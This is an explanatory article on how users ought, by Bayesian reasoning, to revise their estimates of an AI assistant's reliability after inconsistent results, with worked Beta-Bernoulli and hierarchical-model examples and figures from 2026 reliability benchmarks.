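# How users update their expectations of an AI assistant's capability when its performance is inconsistent

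## What users estimate, and what inconsistent performance is

People judge what an AI assistant can do largely from how it handles the work they give it. The results can be hard to interpret because assistants often succeed at one task and fail at another that looks just like it. Probability theory provides a standard for how users should revise their beliefs after each result, and researchers have run experiments on how closely people follow it. Users will pass on an assistant's mistakes if they overrate it, and will do work by hand that it could have done if they underrate it.

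Suppose a person asks an AI assistant whether to walk or drive to a coffee shop 100 metres away, and it recommends walking. The person then says that their car needs cleaning and asks the same question about a car wash 100 metres away. The assistant again recommends walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) describes a test of this pair of questions on seven language models, the systems that underlie AI assistants. Six of them favoured walking to the car wash in all six wordings of the question. They favoured walking to the coffee shop even more strongly, so they gave sound advice on only one of the two errands. Few people would find either question hard. A user who has seen both answers has to decide what to expect on a third errand, and perhaps on unrelated tasks.

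### Reliability, perceived capability, trust and reliance

*Reliability* is the chance that the assistant succeeds at a given kind of task. An assistant therefore has many reliabilities, which depend on how one sorts tasks into kinds. For example, an assistant that always recommends walking is right half the time if the two errands count as one kind of task. If errands that require bringing the car count as a separate kind, the assistant is always wrong about those and always right about the others. Gans (2026) argues in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that users care about reliability at the task in front of them but usually see only coarse signals of overall quality.

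*Perceived capability* is the user's belief about how reliable the assistant is across tasks, and it may be wrong. It includes how sure the user is. A new failure should lower an estimate of 80% much more if the estimate is based on five attempts than if it is based on five hundred. *Trust* is the user's willingness to depend on the assistant for a task where failure would have bad consequences. *Reliance* is the act of using its output or handing it the task.

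These four usually move together, so they are easy to confuse, but any one can change while the others stay the same. Suppose a bookkeeper has an assistant sort invoices into tax categories. The assistant gets 95 in 100 right, and the bookkeeper believes its accuracy is roughly that, is happy to leave the job to it, and does so.

- The provider swaps the underlying model overnight and reliability falls to 85%. Until the bookkeeper sees some results, nothing else has changed.
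- The assistant stays as it was, but the bookkeeper hears of another firm's bad experience and lowers the estimate to 93%. That is still good enough, so the bookkeeper remains as willing as before and hands over the same invoices.
- The tax authority raises its fines for misfiled invoices. The assistant and the bookkeeper's estimate are both unchanged, yet the bookkeeper is now less willing to depend on it. With a deadline close and nobody else free, the invoices go to the assistant anyway.
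- The firm bans outside software for a month. Reliance stops, and the other three stay where they were.

An experimenter who records only whether people took an assistant's advice therefore cannot infer what they believed about the assistant. *Calibrated trust* is trust that matches the assistant's actual reliability on the task at hand, though how to measure that match is a separate problem.

### Four things a user may call inconsistency

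Performance is *inconsistent* here when an assistant succeeds on some attempts and fails on others that the user regards as the same or similar. At least four situations fit this definition, and they support quite different predictions.

One is variation between runs, where the same request gets different results. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports asking Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, the car-wash question 20 times under each of three sets of background instructions. With one set, the model gave the right answer, to drive, 6 times out of 20. A user of that assistant can predict that about three in ten attempts will succeed, but not which ones. Asking again is worthwhile if the user can recognise a right answer. Of the other two sets, one produced no right answers and the other produced 20. Companies that build products on a model usually write these instructions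 and users seldom see them, so two people could use the same model through different products and form opposite but equally well-founded views of it.

Reliability can also differ sharply between tasks that look alike to people. This is *uneven reliability*, which many writers call jaggedness. An assistant that recommends walking on both errands may do so every time, in which case asking again does not help. A user who notices that only one of the errands requires the car to be there can predict nearly every result. Before the user notices this, the successes and failures look random.

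Reliability can also differ between domains. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested models as customer-service and office-support agents. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 68.6% of attempts at retail tasks but on 8.3% at car-insurance tasks. Because the domain is clear from the request, a user can predict performance fairly well by keeping a separate estimate for each. A user who regards customer service as one kind of work, and bases expectations on the retail results, would overestimate the model on car-insurance tasks.

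Finally, the assistant may change over time, as providers replace models and the databases and file formats around them change. Recent results then deserve more weight than old ones. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore recommend repeating tests at intervals, since reliability can decline without anyone noticing.

A short record such as success, success, failure, success can have several explanations, each of which might call for a different response. If the assistant's performance varies randomly, it might be sensible to try again. If the tasks differed in some hidden way, the user might look for that difference. If the assistant's ability varies by domain, the user might judge each domain separately, and if the assistant has changed over time, the user might discount older results. Much of the difficulty of updating on an assistant's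 performance comes from not knowing which explanation applies.

### The jagged frontier

The best-known phrase for uneven reliability, "jagged technological frontier", comes from a field experiment on management consultants and GPT-4, then a leading model from OpenAI. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues released the working paper in September 2023, and *Organization Science* published it in March 2026. The phrase means that tasks that seem about equally difficult to people can fall on opposite sides of the boundary of what the AI can do.

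Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts for it. One assignment was to develop a new product and plan its launch. The consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster, and produced work that human graders rated about 32% higher in quality. The other assignment was a brand-strategy case in which the consultants had to reconcile spreadsheet data with clues in interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% of answers were correct, compared with 70.6% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 plus the overview. GPT-4 analysed the numbers correctly but missed an insight in the interviews, and consultants tended to adopt its wrong conclusion.

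Two kinds of assignment are enough to show that such a frontier existed, but not how jagged it was, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. The result for the overview is the most relevant here, since consultants who received this brief instruction gave worse answers. Perhaps it raised their opinion of GPT-4 more than their skill with it. But the figures cover only the answers, so they can't show whether consultants adopted wrong ones because of a mistaken belief about GPT-4 or simply because they didn't check.

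### How inconsistent current assistants are

Assistants have improved a great deal since then, but measurements from 2026 suggest that much of their inconsistency remains.

The most complete data on repeated attempts come from Li and colleagues. They built 507 tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim. In each task, the model talks to a simulated customer, looks up information, and changes records in a database. Software then checks that the right records changed and no others did. Each model attempted every task 20 times. The table shows the results for four of the 18 models, and its last column was calculated by subtraction.

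| Model | Success per attempt | Tasks solved 20 times of 20 | Tasks never solved | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 | 334 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 | 408 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same average, with a gap within the margin of error, but they would be very different to work with. Claude Opus 5 either always or never solved about two thirds of the tasks, so most of the inconsistency a user would experience is between tasks. GPT-5.4 gave mixed results on about two thirds of them, so its inconsistency is largely between runs of the same task. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 show the same contrast more strongly. The simulated customer's wording varied between attempts after a fixed opening request, so some of the mixed results may reflect sensitivity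 to phrasing. A user might well count a differently worded attempt as a similar task rather than the same one.

Tests on other kinds of work show a similar pattern. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that operate a computer, the success rate was about 78% when one success in ten runs was enough and about 36% when all ten runs had to succeed. *CUA-SWE* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 62.1% of software tasks involving games in at least one of three attempts and 34.5% in all three. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks passed at least once in five runs, and 12 of them passed every time. In each case, about half of the tasks solved at least once were solved every time. The numbers of runs differ, so the similarity between these results is partly luck, but a single success was clearly a poor guarantee of the next.

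Rabanser and colleagues tested whether models are becoming more consistent by running 15 of them, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. They turned off deliberate randomness in the models' output where the providers allow it. They scored each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the scores over tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.36 if four of the five succeed. Scores remained low for all the models and improved little over the period, even though accuracy rose substantially. Smaller models often scored as high as larger ones or higher. Many models were also sensitive to rewording that kept the meaning of the instructions, though the newest were modestly less so. The study covers two benchmarks and one way of setting up the models for each, so the same trend may not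 hold elsewhere.

There is also good evidence that models' capabilities are uneven. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops or the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, a model with strong results in reasoning and coding, got 3.5%. *AwarenessBench* (2026) compares scores across a range of cognitive functions. The best model beat all three human groups on 69.2% of the functions, but the models' scores spanned an average of 45.27 points across functions, compared with 9.44 for the human groups. This probably exaggerates the contrast with any one person, because averaging over a group smooths out individual strengths and weaknesses.

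However, not every superficial change makes a model fail. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) changed names and numbers in 1,000 school mathematics problems, and Claude Haiku 4.5, using ordinary step-by-step reasoning, went from right to wrong on only 1.8% of them. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) wrote the same quantity in several forms, such as a decimal, a fraction and a percentage. Five systems answered between 96.9% and 99.6% of the individual problems correctly, and got every version of a problem right in 84.8% to 98.1% of cases. Users would therefore also be wrong to expect every change in wording to cause an error. How well one result predicts performance on a similar task depends on the assistant and on how the tasks are similar.

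### Prior, posterior and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how to take a result into account. The user starts with a *prior*, a set of beliefs about how likely various possibilities are before seeing the result. For each possibility the user asks how probable the result would be if that possibility were true. Possibilities that made the result more probable than it was overall gain credence, and the rest lose it, in proportion. The revised beliefs are the *posterior*, and they serve as the prior for the next result. In notation, with *h* for a hypothesis about the assistant and *r* for the result:

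P(*h* | *r*) = P(*r* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*r*)

Here P(*h*) is the prior, P(*h* | *r*) is the posterior, P(*r* | *h*) is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, and P(*r*) is its probability averaged over all the hypotheses.

If we draw one of Claude Opus 5's recorded attempts at random and find that it succeeded, we can use the counts in the table to calculate the probability that the model solved that task all 20 times. The prior is 241/507, or 0.475. Success is certain on a task the model always solved, and the overall probability of success is 0.665, so the posterior is 1 × 0.475 / 0.665, or about 0.71. The same calculation gives 0.39 for GPT-5.4 and 0.23 for Kimi-K3.

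The same reasoning applies to failures. If the attempt failed, the chance that the model never solved the task in 20 tries is about 0.62 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.26 for GPT-5.4. Trying again after a failure is therefore much more likely to succeed with GPT-5.4, even though the two models' averages are nearly equal. Someone using an assistant at work has no such table and must base the prior on experience, reputation or guesswork.

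## How one success or failure should change an estimate

The Beta–Bernoulli model uses numbers to represent a user's estimate of an assistant's reliability and how sure the user is of that estimate. Addition and division are then enough to calculate how a success or failure should change them. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) used the model as the standard for judging how people revise their beliefs about an AI system, and found that people revise them too little.

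### The Beta–Bernoulli model

Suppose a lawyer has an assistant look up the notice period in leases. Each answer is right or wrong, and the assistant is right with some probability *q*, which is the same for every lease. Attempts like these are Bernoulli trials. The lawyer doesn't know *q*, but can describe a belief about it with a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Beta(*a*, *b*) gives each possible value of *q* a weight proportional to

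*q*ᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − *q*)ᵇ⁻¹

More weight goes to high success rates when *a* is large compared with *b*, and the curve gets narrower as both numbers grow.

To apply Bayes' rule, the lawyer multiplies the weight of each possible rate by the probability of the result at that rate. A success has probability *q*, so the multiplication adds one to the exponent of *q*, and Beta(*a*, *b*) becomes Beta(*a* + 1, *b*). A failure has probability 1 − *q*, so Beta(*a*, *b*) becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + 1). The starting values are usually interpreted as imagined past results, with *a* successes and *b* failures, but they need not be whole numbers. *Bayesian Power‐Based Sample Size Determination for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, for example, uses Beta(1.4, 0.6) for a belief that has a mean of 0.7 and carries the weight of two results.

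The mean of the distribution, *a* / (*a* + *b*), is the user's estimate of the success rate. It is also the probability the user should give to the next answer being right. If we write *p* for this mean and *S* for the total *a* + *b*, the rule for any number of results is

new estimate = (*S* × *p* + successes) / (*S* + attempts)

Say the lawyer starts with Beta(9, 1), so that *p* is 0.90 and *S* is 10. A wrong first answer lowers the estimate to 9/11, or 0.82, while a right one raises it to 10/11, or 0.91.

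The failure lowers the estimate by eight percentage points and the success raises it by less than one, although the lawyer has treated both results in the same way. A single result moves the estimate by (result − *p*) / (*S* + 1), where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and a failure is much further from 0.90 than a success is. The lawyer expects nine successes for every failure, so the increases and decreases cancel on average. After the failure, it would take nine successes in a row to bring the estimate back to 0.90. Users who react far more strongly to an assistant's failures than to its successes may therefore be following Bayes' rule, if they began with a high estimate. For a user who started at 0.10, a success should move the estimate nine times as far as a failure.

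### Prior strength

The total *S* is the strength of the prior. Statisticians who design clinical trials call it the effective sample size, which *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* explains as the number of observations the prior is worth. *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, a chapter of the textbook *Bayes Rules!*, derives the new estimate as a weighted average of the old estimate and the observed success rate. After *n* attempts, the old estimate has weight *S* / (*S* + *n*) and the observed success rate has weight *n* / (*S* + *n*). A single result therefore has weight 1/11 if the prior is worth ten observations and 1/101 if it is worth a hundred.

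A second lawyer also puts the assistant's success rate at 0.90, but has used it for longer and starts from Beta(90, 10). The same failure lowers this lawyer's estimate only to 90/101, or 0.89. The table compares the two lawyers with a newcomer who starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every success rate as equally likely. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations, which measure how unsure each user is.

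| Prior | Before | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 (0.289) | 0.67 (0.236) | 0.33 (0.236) |
| Beta(9, 1) | 0.90 (0.090) | 0.91 (0.083) | 0.82 (0.111) |
| Beta(90, 10) | 0.90 (0.030) | 0.90 (0.030) | 0.89 (0.031) |

All three can be reasonable. A prior should be stronger when the user's earlier evidence is more relevant to the task, so a user who has only read an advertisement should not start at Beta(90, 10). The differences also shrink as results accumulate. If the assistant gets 12 of the next 20 leases right, the two lawyers' estimates are 0.70 and 0.85. If it gets 120 of 200 right, they are 0.61 and 0.70, and both will approach 0.60 if that success rate continues.

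An exception is a prior that rules out some values. Bayes Rules! gives the example of a researcher who is certain that a rate cannot exceed 0.25 and then sees 8 successes in 10 trials. The researcher's estimate moves up towards 0.25 but can never pass it, however many successes follow. The prior gives every higher rate a weight of zero, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Likewise, a user who is convinced that no AI could succeed at legal work more than a quarter of the time will never raise their estimate above that.

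People rarely know how many results their opinion is worth, but two questions are enough to estimate it. Biswas and colleagues asked participants how accurate they would think an AI was if its next answer were correct, and if it were incorrect. In the model, the gap between the two estimates is 1 / (*S* + 1), where *S* is the strength of the opinion, measured in results. Someone who says 91% and 82% has a gap of nine points, which implies a strength of about ten. This works only if the answers could come from a beta prior. Some can't, such as a lower estimate after a success than after a failure, and the researchers planned in advance several ways to handle such answers.

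### When a result leaves the user less sure

A new result can make a user less certain. For the lawyer with the Beta(9, 1) prior, a success reduces the standard deviation from 0.090 to 0.083, but a failure raises it to 0.111. The failure also lowers the success rate that the lawyer can be 95% sure the assistant exceeds, from 0.72 to 0.61.

The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, shows why. For a beta distribution it equals *p*(1 − *p*) / (*S* + 1). Any result adds one to *S*, which here increases the denominator by 9%. But the failure also moves the estimate from 0.90 towards the middle of the scale, where success rates have more room to vary, and this increases the numerator by 65%. The variance therefore rises, and the lawyer is less certain of the success rate despite having more evidence. Cook's *Posterior variance* notes that variance may rise after unexpected data,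 although precision, meaning the count of real and imagined results, always rises.

Cook (2026), in *Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?*, proves that a success always reduces the variance if *b* is at most twice *a*. By symmetry, a failure always reduces it if *a* is at most twice *b*, that is, if the estimate was no higher than two thirds. For a prior worth ten results, a failure increases the variance if the estimate was above about 0.69. It is therefore normal for users who expected an assistant to do well to become less certain of their estimate after a failure.

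Such users can still expect to become more certain on average. The lawyer sees a 90% chance of a success, which would narrow the distribution, and a 10% chance of a failure, which would widen it. Weighted by those chances, the variance after the next result is 10/11 of its current value, and in general the fraction is *S* / (*S* + 1). If the next result is a failure, three successes after it bring the standard deviation back to 0.090, but the estimate recovers only to 0.86.

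### Surprise and change of belief

The *surprise* of a result is the negative logarithm of the probability the user gave it beforehand. In base 2, surprise is measured in bits, and each extra bit means the result was half as probable. If the user gave a 10% chance of failure, a failure has 3.3 bits of surprise and a success has 0.15.

Equally surprising results can call for very different changes to an estimate. The failure carried 3.3 bits of surprise for both lawyers, but it should lower one estimate by eight points and the other by one. A third lawyer, whose prior has a different shape, should lower the estimate much further. This lawyer is 90% sure that the firm bought the premium version of the assistant, which gets 95% of leases right, but thinks it may have bought the basic version, which gets 45% right. The overall estimate is again 0.90, so a failure again carries 3.3 bits. But a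 failure is eleven times as probable with the basic version as with the premium one. After seeing one, the lawyer should think the basic version slightly more likely than not and lower the estimate to 0.675.

Whatever the shape of the prior, a failure lowers the estimate by the prior variance divided by the probability of failure. All three lawyers put that probability at 0.10, so a failure surprises them equally, and their estimates fall by different amounts only because their prior variances differ. The variance is largest for the lawyer who is unsure which version the firm bought.

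*Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (Itti and Baldi) measures the change in the whole belief, not just in its mean. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. This is the logarithm of each hypothesis's new probability divided by its old one, averaged over the hypotheses and weighted by the new probabilities. The failure produces a change of 0.06 bits under Beta(90, 10), 0.54 under Beta(9, 1) and 0.90 for the lawyer with two versions in mind. The low figure for the experienced lawyer fits the general result in *Of bits and wows* (Baldi and Itti, 2010) that, during Bayesian learning, the change in belief shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of past examples.

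Confusingly, Itti and Baldi also call this change "surprise". Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, count 18 mathematical definitions of the word. They show that the change in belief can't be calculated from the improbability of the result alone, because it depends on the full distribution of the user's beliefs. But improbability does limit the change. No hypothesis can become more than 1 / P(*r*) times as probable as it was, where P(*r*) is the probability of the result, so the divergence is never larger than the surprise calculated from P(*r*). A success the user expected therefore can't change their beliefs much, but an unexpected failure may change them a lot or not at all.

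The extreme case is a result that is improbable whichever hypothesis is true. Itti and Baldi point out that such a result does not help in choosing between hypotheses. Users of AI assistants encounter real cases of this, although *Novelty or Surprise?* calls a version of Itti and Baldi's example very hypothetical. Suppose the internet connection drops on one request in 500, whichever version of the assistant the firm has bought. When it drops, the lawyer gets no answer. That result carries 9 bits of surprise but should not change the lawyer's opinion of the assistant.

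*Multiple signals in anterior cingulate cortex* describes an experiment that separated surprise from updating in people. Participants looked at dots that usually appeared in one region of a screen. Sometimes a grey dot appeared somewhere unexpected, and later dots returned to the usual region. At other times the unexpected dot had a new colour, which meant that the following dots would appear near it. Brain scans showed activity around the anterior cingulate cortex that was related to updating and not just to surprise. A user who sees an assistant fail usually has no cue like the colour, and has to judge from the failure itself whether it was a one-off.

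### What the model assumes

The formula for the new estimate assumes that the assistant has a single, fixed success rate, that its attempts are independent given that rate, and that the user observes every result correctly.

If they hold, the order of the results doesn't matter. The probability of a particular record is the product of one factor of *q* for each success and one factor of 1 − *q* for each failure, and a product is the same in any order. From Beta(9, 1), a success and then a failure takes the estimate from 0.90 to 0.91 to 0.83. A failure and then a success takes it from 0.90 to 0.82 to 0.83. *Bayes Rules!* works through a larger example, about the proportion of people who would obey an order to give someone electric shocks. Starting from Beta(1, 10), a psychologist sees 1 of 10 people obey on the first day, 17 of 20 on the second and 8 of 10 on the third. The estimate after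 the first day is 0.10. It would be 0.43 if the days were reversed, but the final estimate is 0.53 in either order.

So if a user's final opinion depends on whether the failures came early or late, the user is either departing from Bayes' rule or not making these assumptions. Users can have good reason not to make them, because the provider may have replaced the underlying model, or the assistant may be more reliable on some leases than on others that look alike.

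Repeated attempts at the same request may not be independent. The assistant may misread a badly scanned lease the same way each time, so five wrong answers about it are little more evidence than one. Counting them as five failures would lower the lawyer's Beta(9, 1) estimate from 0.90 to 0.60, when it should be close to 0.82.

The results are independent only once the assistant's success rate is given. For a user who doesn't know that rate, each success makes the next one a little more probable, and without that connection the user could learn nothing from the results.

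### Errors the user doesn't notice

The assumption that users observe results correctly is often the least realistic. People use assistants partly for work they can't easily check, and someone who hasn't opened the lease usually can't tell a wrong notice period from a right one. In the experiment with management consultants, those who adopted GPT-4's wrong conclusion about the brand strategy presumably took it for a success.

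Suppose the lawyer recognises every right answer but notices only a fraction *d* of the wrong ones. The probability that an answer looks right is then 1 − *d*(1 − *q*). If the assistant is right 70% of the time and the lawyer notices half of its errors, 85% of its answers will look right. A lawyer who counts each of these as a success will settle on an estimate near 0.85. More results will make the lawyer more confident in this wrong estimate. After 1,000 leases its standard deviation will be about 0.011, so the lawyer will consider the true figure of 0.70 almost impossible.

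A lawyer who knows the value of *d* can correct for it. If half of all errors go unnoticed, an answer that looks right should raise the Beta(9, 1) estimate from 0.9 to 0.904 rather than 0.909, less than half the usual gain. An error that the lawyer notices should lower it to 0.82, just as if all errors were visible, because noticing an error still proves that there was one. The noticed error is more surprising, at 4.3 bits instead of 3.3, because the lawyer expected to notice fewer errors, but this doesn't change how far the estimate should fall.

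A user may also reject a right answer because it contradicts something the user wrongly believes. Such mistakes weaken the evidence from failures. If the lawyer accepts half of all wrong answers and also rejects a tenth of the right ones, an answer that looks wrong should lower the estimate only to 0.88.

In practice users seldom know how many errors they miss, and they can't work it out from the record of apparent successes. If an assistant's answers look right 85% of the time, it may be right 85% of the time with a user who catches every error, 70% with a user who catches half of them, or 40% with a user who catches a quarter. All three possibilities fit the record equally well, so the user's estimate depends on the prior, no matter how long the record is.

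Biswas and colleagues avoided this problem by showing participants the correct answer after every attempt. They argue that without this feedback, it would be hard to separate a reaction to the AI's performance from uncertainty about the task itself. They add that many real applications allow similar checks, such as running code or looking up citations. Such checks help, but they can miss errors, since a program that runs without crashing may still calculate the wrong thing. The experiment is a sound test of how people learn from known results, but it probably overstates how much feedback a typical user gets.

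The remedy is to check some answers against the leases themselves. If the lawyer reads 20 randomly chosen leases and finds that the assistant got 14 right, the Beta(9, 1) estimate falls to 23/30, or 0.77. Those 20 results meet the assumption and are a better guide to the assistant's reliability than 1,000 answers that merely looked right. The leases have to be chosen at random because if the lawyer checked only the answers that seemed odd, the sample would contain too many errors.

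## Why mixed results on similar tasks leave users uncertain

Suppose the lawyer's assistant finds the notice period in a lease and then misreads the break clause, which lets a tenant leave early. To the lawyer, the two lookups seem like much the same job. It is natural to conclude that the lawyer should now be less sure how the assistant will handle the rent-review clause. The argument runs as follows:

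1. The tasks look alike.
2. Results on tasks that look alike are evidence about one another.
3. The results disagree.
4. So the user should be less sure about the next task of this sort.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on how the user believes reliability varies between tasks. Under one common set of beliefs, the conclusion is usually false.

### When one success rate covers every task

The main objection is that a mixed record is still informative. Suppose the assistant has the same success rate for every kind of clause, as in the beta model, and the lawyer starts with a flat prior, which has a standard deviation of 0.29. The standard deviation falls to 0.08 if all of the first ten answers are right, and to 0.14 if only five are. The mixed record still halves the lawyer's uncertainty because it is good evidence that the rate is somewhere in the middle.

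Mixed results are normal even when an assistant's success rate is steady. An assistant that succeeds 60% of the time will succeed ten times in a row, or fail ten times in a row, in less than 1% of sets of ten attempts.

Mixed results may make a user who expected a good performance slightly less sure, but not for long. For the lawyer who started from Beta(9, 1), five right answers in ten raise the standard deviation from 0.090 to 0.100. Ten right in twenty lower it to 0.087, and it keeps falling if the assistant continues to get half the answers right.

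The argument is appealing partly because "less sure about the next task" can refer either to the assistant's success rate or to its next answer. The lawyer with the flat prior gave the next answer a 50% chance of being right before seeing any results, and gives it the same chance after five successes in ten. Ten successes in ten would have raised the chance to 92%. So mixed results can leave a user much more certain about the success rate but no better able to predict the next answer.

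### Whether similar tasks share a success rate

The objection works only if one rate covers all the lookups, which may not be true even if they look alike to the lawyer. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that cases which differ for an AI system may look identical to its user, who then can't see why it sometimes fails. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) imagine a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone who saw it succeed at the first two would probably trust it with the third.

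People treat results on similar tasks as evidence about one another. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018) reports a study in which 32 people watched a household robot perform two tasks, then rated how much they trusted it to do others. "Trust" meant belief in the robot's competence, which this report calls perceived capability. On a seven-point scale, ratings for a new task in the same category, such as picking up a different object, differed from the rating for the observed task by 0.28 points on average. For a task in another category, such as moving around a room, the difference was 1.78 points. The demonstrations also changed people's ratings for tasks in other categories, but less than for tasks in the same category. Results were similar for a simulated self-driving car.

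This experiment shows what people assume but not whether their assumptions are correct, because the researchers programmed each success and failure in advance. It also doesn't test how people respond to mixed results, because each participant saw either two successes or two failures.

How well a real assistant's result on one task predicts its result on a similar one depends on what differs between them. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* compares exact repeats of a task with runs that differed only in cosmetic details of the computer's environment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all three of three identical runs on 61.2% of tasks. When two of the three runs had cosmetic changes, the figure was 55.7%. An agent built on GPT-5 went from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be chance, and one built on Kimi 2.5 hardly changed. A success therefore predicted success on a cosmetically altered task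 almost as well as on an identical one. The errands to the coffee shop and the car wash also look alike, but success on one goes with failure on the other.

A user who doesn't know which of these cases applies should let results on one task partly shape their expectations for the next. Biswas and colleagues describe rational users as resetting their beliefs when they move to a new task, but resetting is rational only if the user knows that reliability on the old task has no bearing on reliability on the new one.

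### Learning how much success rates vary

The argument holds for a user who thinks that each kind of task may have its own success rate, and who is also learning how much those rates vary. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model. The user has beliefs about the rate for each kind of task and, at a higher level, about how the rates are spread. The higher-level beliefs determine how much a result on one kind of task should affect expectations about another.

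A lawyer might be 90% confident that an assistant has a single accuracy rate for all clause lookups, and 10% confident that it has a separate rate for each kind of clause. In both cases the lawyer starts with a flat prior over the rates. After the assistant gets five notice periods right in a row, the lawyer's estimate of its accuracy on rent reviews, which are still untested, rises to 0.82, with a standard deviation of 0.18.

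Next, the assistant gets five break clauses wrong in a row. After five successes, this would happen about once in 460 times if one success rate covered both kinds of clause, but one time in six if each kind had its own rate. The lawyer's confidence in a single rate should therefore fall from 90% to about 10%. The estimate for rent reviews drops to 0.50, and its standard deviation rises to 0.28, close to the 0.29 for someone who has never seen the assistant work.

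The record here is five successes in ten, the same as for the lawyer who assumed a single rate and ended with a standard deviation of 0.14. The outcome differs because this lawyer allowed for the possibility that results on one kind of clause are weak evidence about another. The arrangement of the failures also matters, because mixed results within each kind suggest a middling rate that applies throughout, while a clean split between kinds suggests that the rates differ. If the assistant had got three of the five notice periods and two of the five break clauses right, confidence in a single rate would have risen slightly to 92%, and the standard deviation for rent reviews would have been 0.16.

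Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, explain a more general version using bags of black and white marbles. β is the average share of each colour across all the bags, and α describes how mixed each bag tends to be. If α is small, nearly every bag is all black or all white, and if it is large, every bag has close to the average mixture. For an assistant, each bag is a kind of task, the marbles are attempts, and the colours are success and failure.

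One simulation gave the model 20 marbles from each of 20 bags. Ten bags held only black marbles and ten held only white. After a single black marble from a new bag, the model predicted that 99% of that bag was black. A version that couldn't learn α or β predicted only 75%, because without the upper level the first 20 bags didn't affect its prediction for the new one. So experience with some kinds of task can teach a user how much weight to give one result on another kind, even if it doesn't tell them whether that result will be good or bad.

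### When similarity is a matter of degree

Tasks rarely divide into clear types. Gans models a user who is learning how large an assistant's errors are across a range of tasks, and who expects closer tasks to have more similar errors. A function called a kernel describes how closely related the user considers each pair of tasks. In one version, the user treats tasks more than a fixed distance apart as unrelated, so a result on one does not affect their beliefs about the other.

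If the kernel (the covariance the user assumes between tasks) never changes, mixed results can't make the user less sure. Suppose the user's estimate of the assistant's error has a variance of 1 on each of two tasks, the correlation between the tasks is 0.8, and measuring the error on a task adds noise with a variance of 0.25. Testing the assistant on one task then cuts the variance for the other to 0.49, whatever the result. The result only affects which way the estimate moves.

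This changes once the user also has to learn how much the assistant's performance varies. In the models that Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014), in *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*, describe, the remaining uncertainty depends on the observed values. *Upgrading from Gaussian Processes to Student's-T Processes* (2018) gives the condition. The user's uncertainty is greater than with a fixed kernel if

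*y*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*y* > *n*

Here *n* is the number of results, *y* lists how far each one was from what the user expected, and *K* contains the variances and covariances that the kernel implies. The left-hand side is large when results differ more than the kernel predicts.

Suppose the user believes two tasks have a correlation of 0.9. If both results are one standard deviation better than expected, the left-hand side is 1.05, which is below 2, so the user ends up more certain than the fixed kernel would imply. If one result is one standard deviation better and the other one standard deviation worse, the left-hand side is 20, and the user ends up much less certain. With a correlation of zero, the left-hand side is 2 in both cases. The same disagreement therefore raises uncertainty if the user thought the tasks were alike, but has no effect if the user thought they were unrelated.

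These models adjust the overall amount of variation but keep the pattern of similarity between tasks fixed. A user can also revise how similar tasks must be for a result on one to apply to another. Suppose the assistant does equally well on notice periods in office leases and in shop leases, but much worse on break clauses. The lawyer might reasonably keep applying results from office leases to shop leases, but stop applying results from one type of clause to another. Each result then applies to fewer tasks, so the same record leaves more of the assistant's work untested.

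### Two assistants that both average 60%

Two assistants can each get 60% of lookups right on average, even if one gets 60% right on every kind of clause and the other always succeeds on 60% of the kinds and never on the rest. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an accuracy figure can't show whether an agent's failures are confined to particular tasks or scattered at random.

On a kind of clause that the lawyer hasn't tried, either assistant has a 60% chance of getting the first answer right. But the chance that the first five answers are all right is 8% (0.6⁵) with the even assistant and 60% with the uneven one. If the uneven assistant gets the first answer right, it will get the other four right too.

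In general, uncertainty about a success rate doesn't change the predicted chance of a single success, which is the average of the possible rates, but it does change the chance of several successes in a row. The chance of two successes is the square of the average plus the variance of the rate. This is 0.36 + 0 = 0.36 for the even assistant and 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60 for the uneven one.

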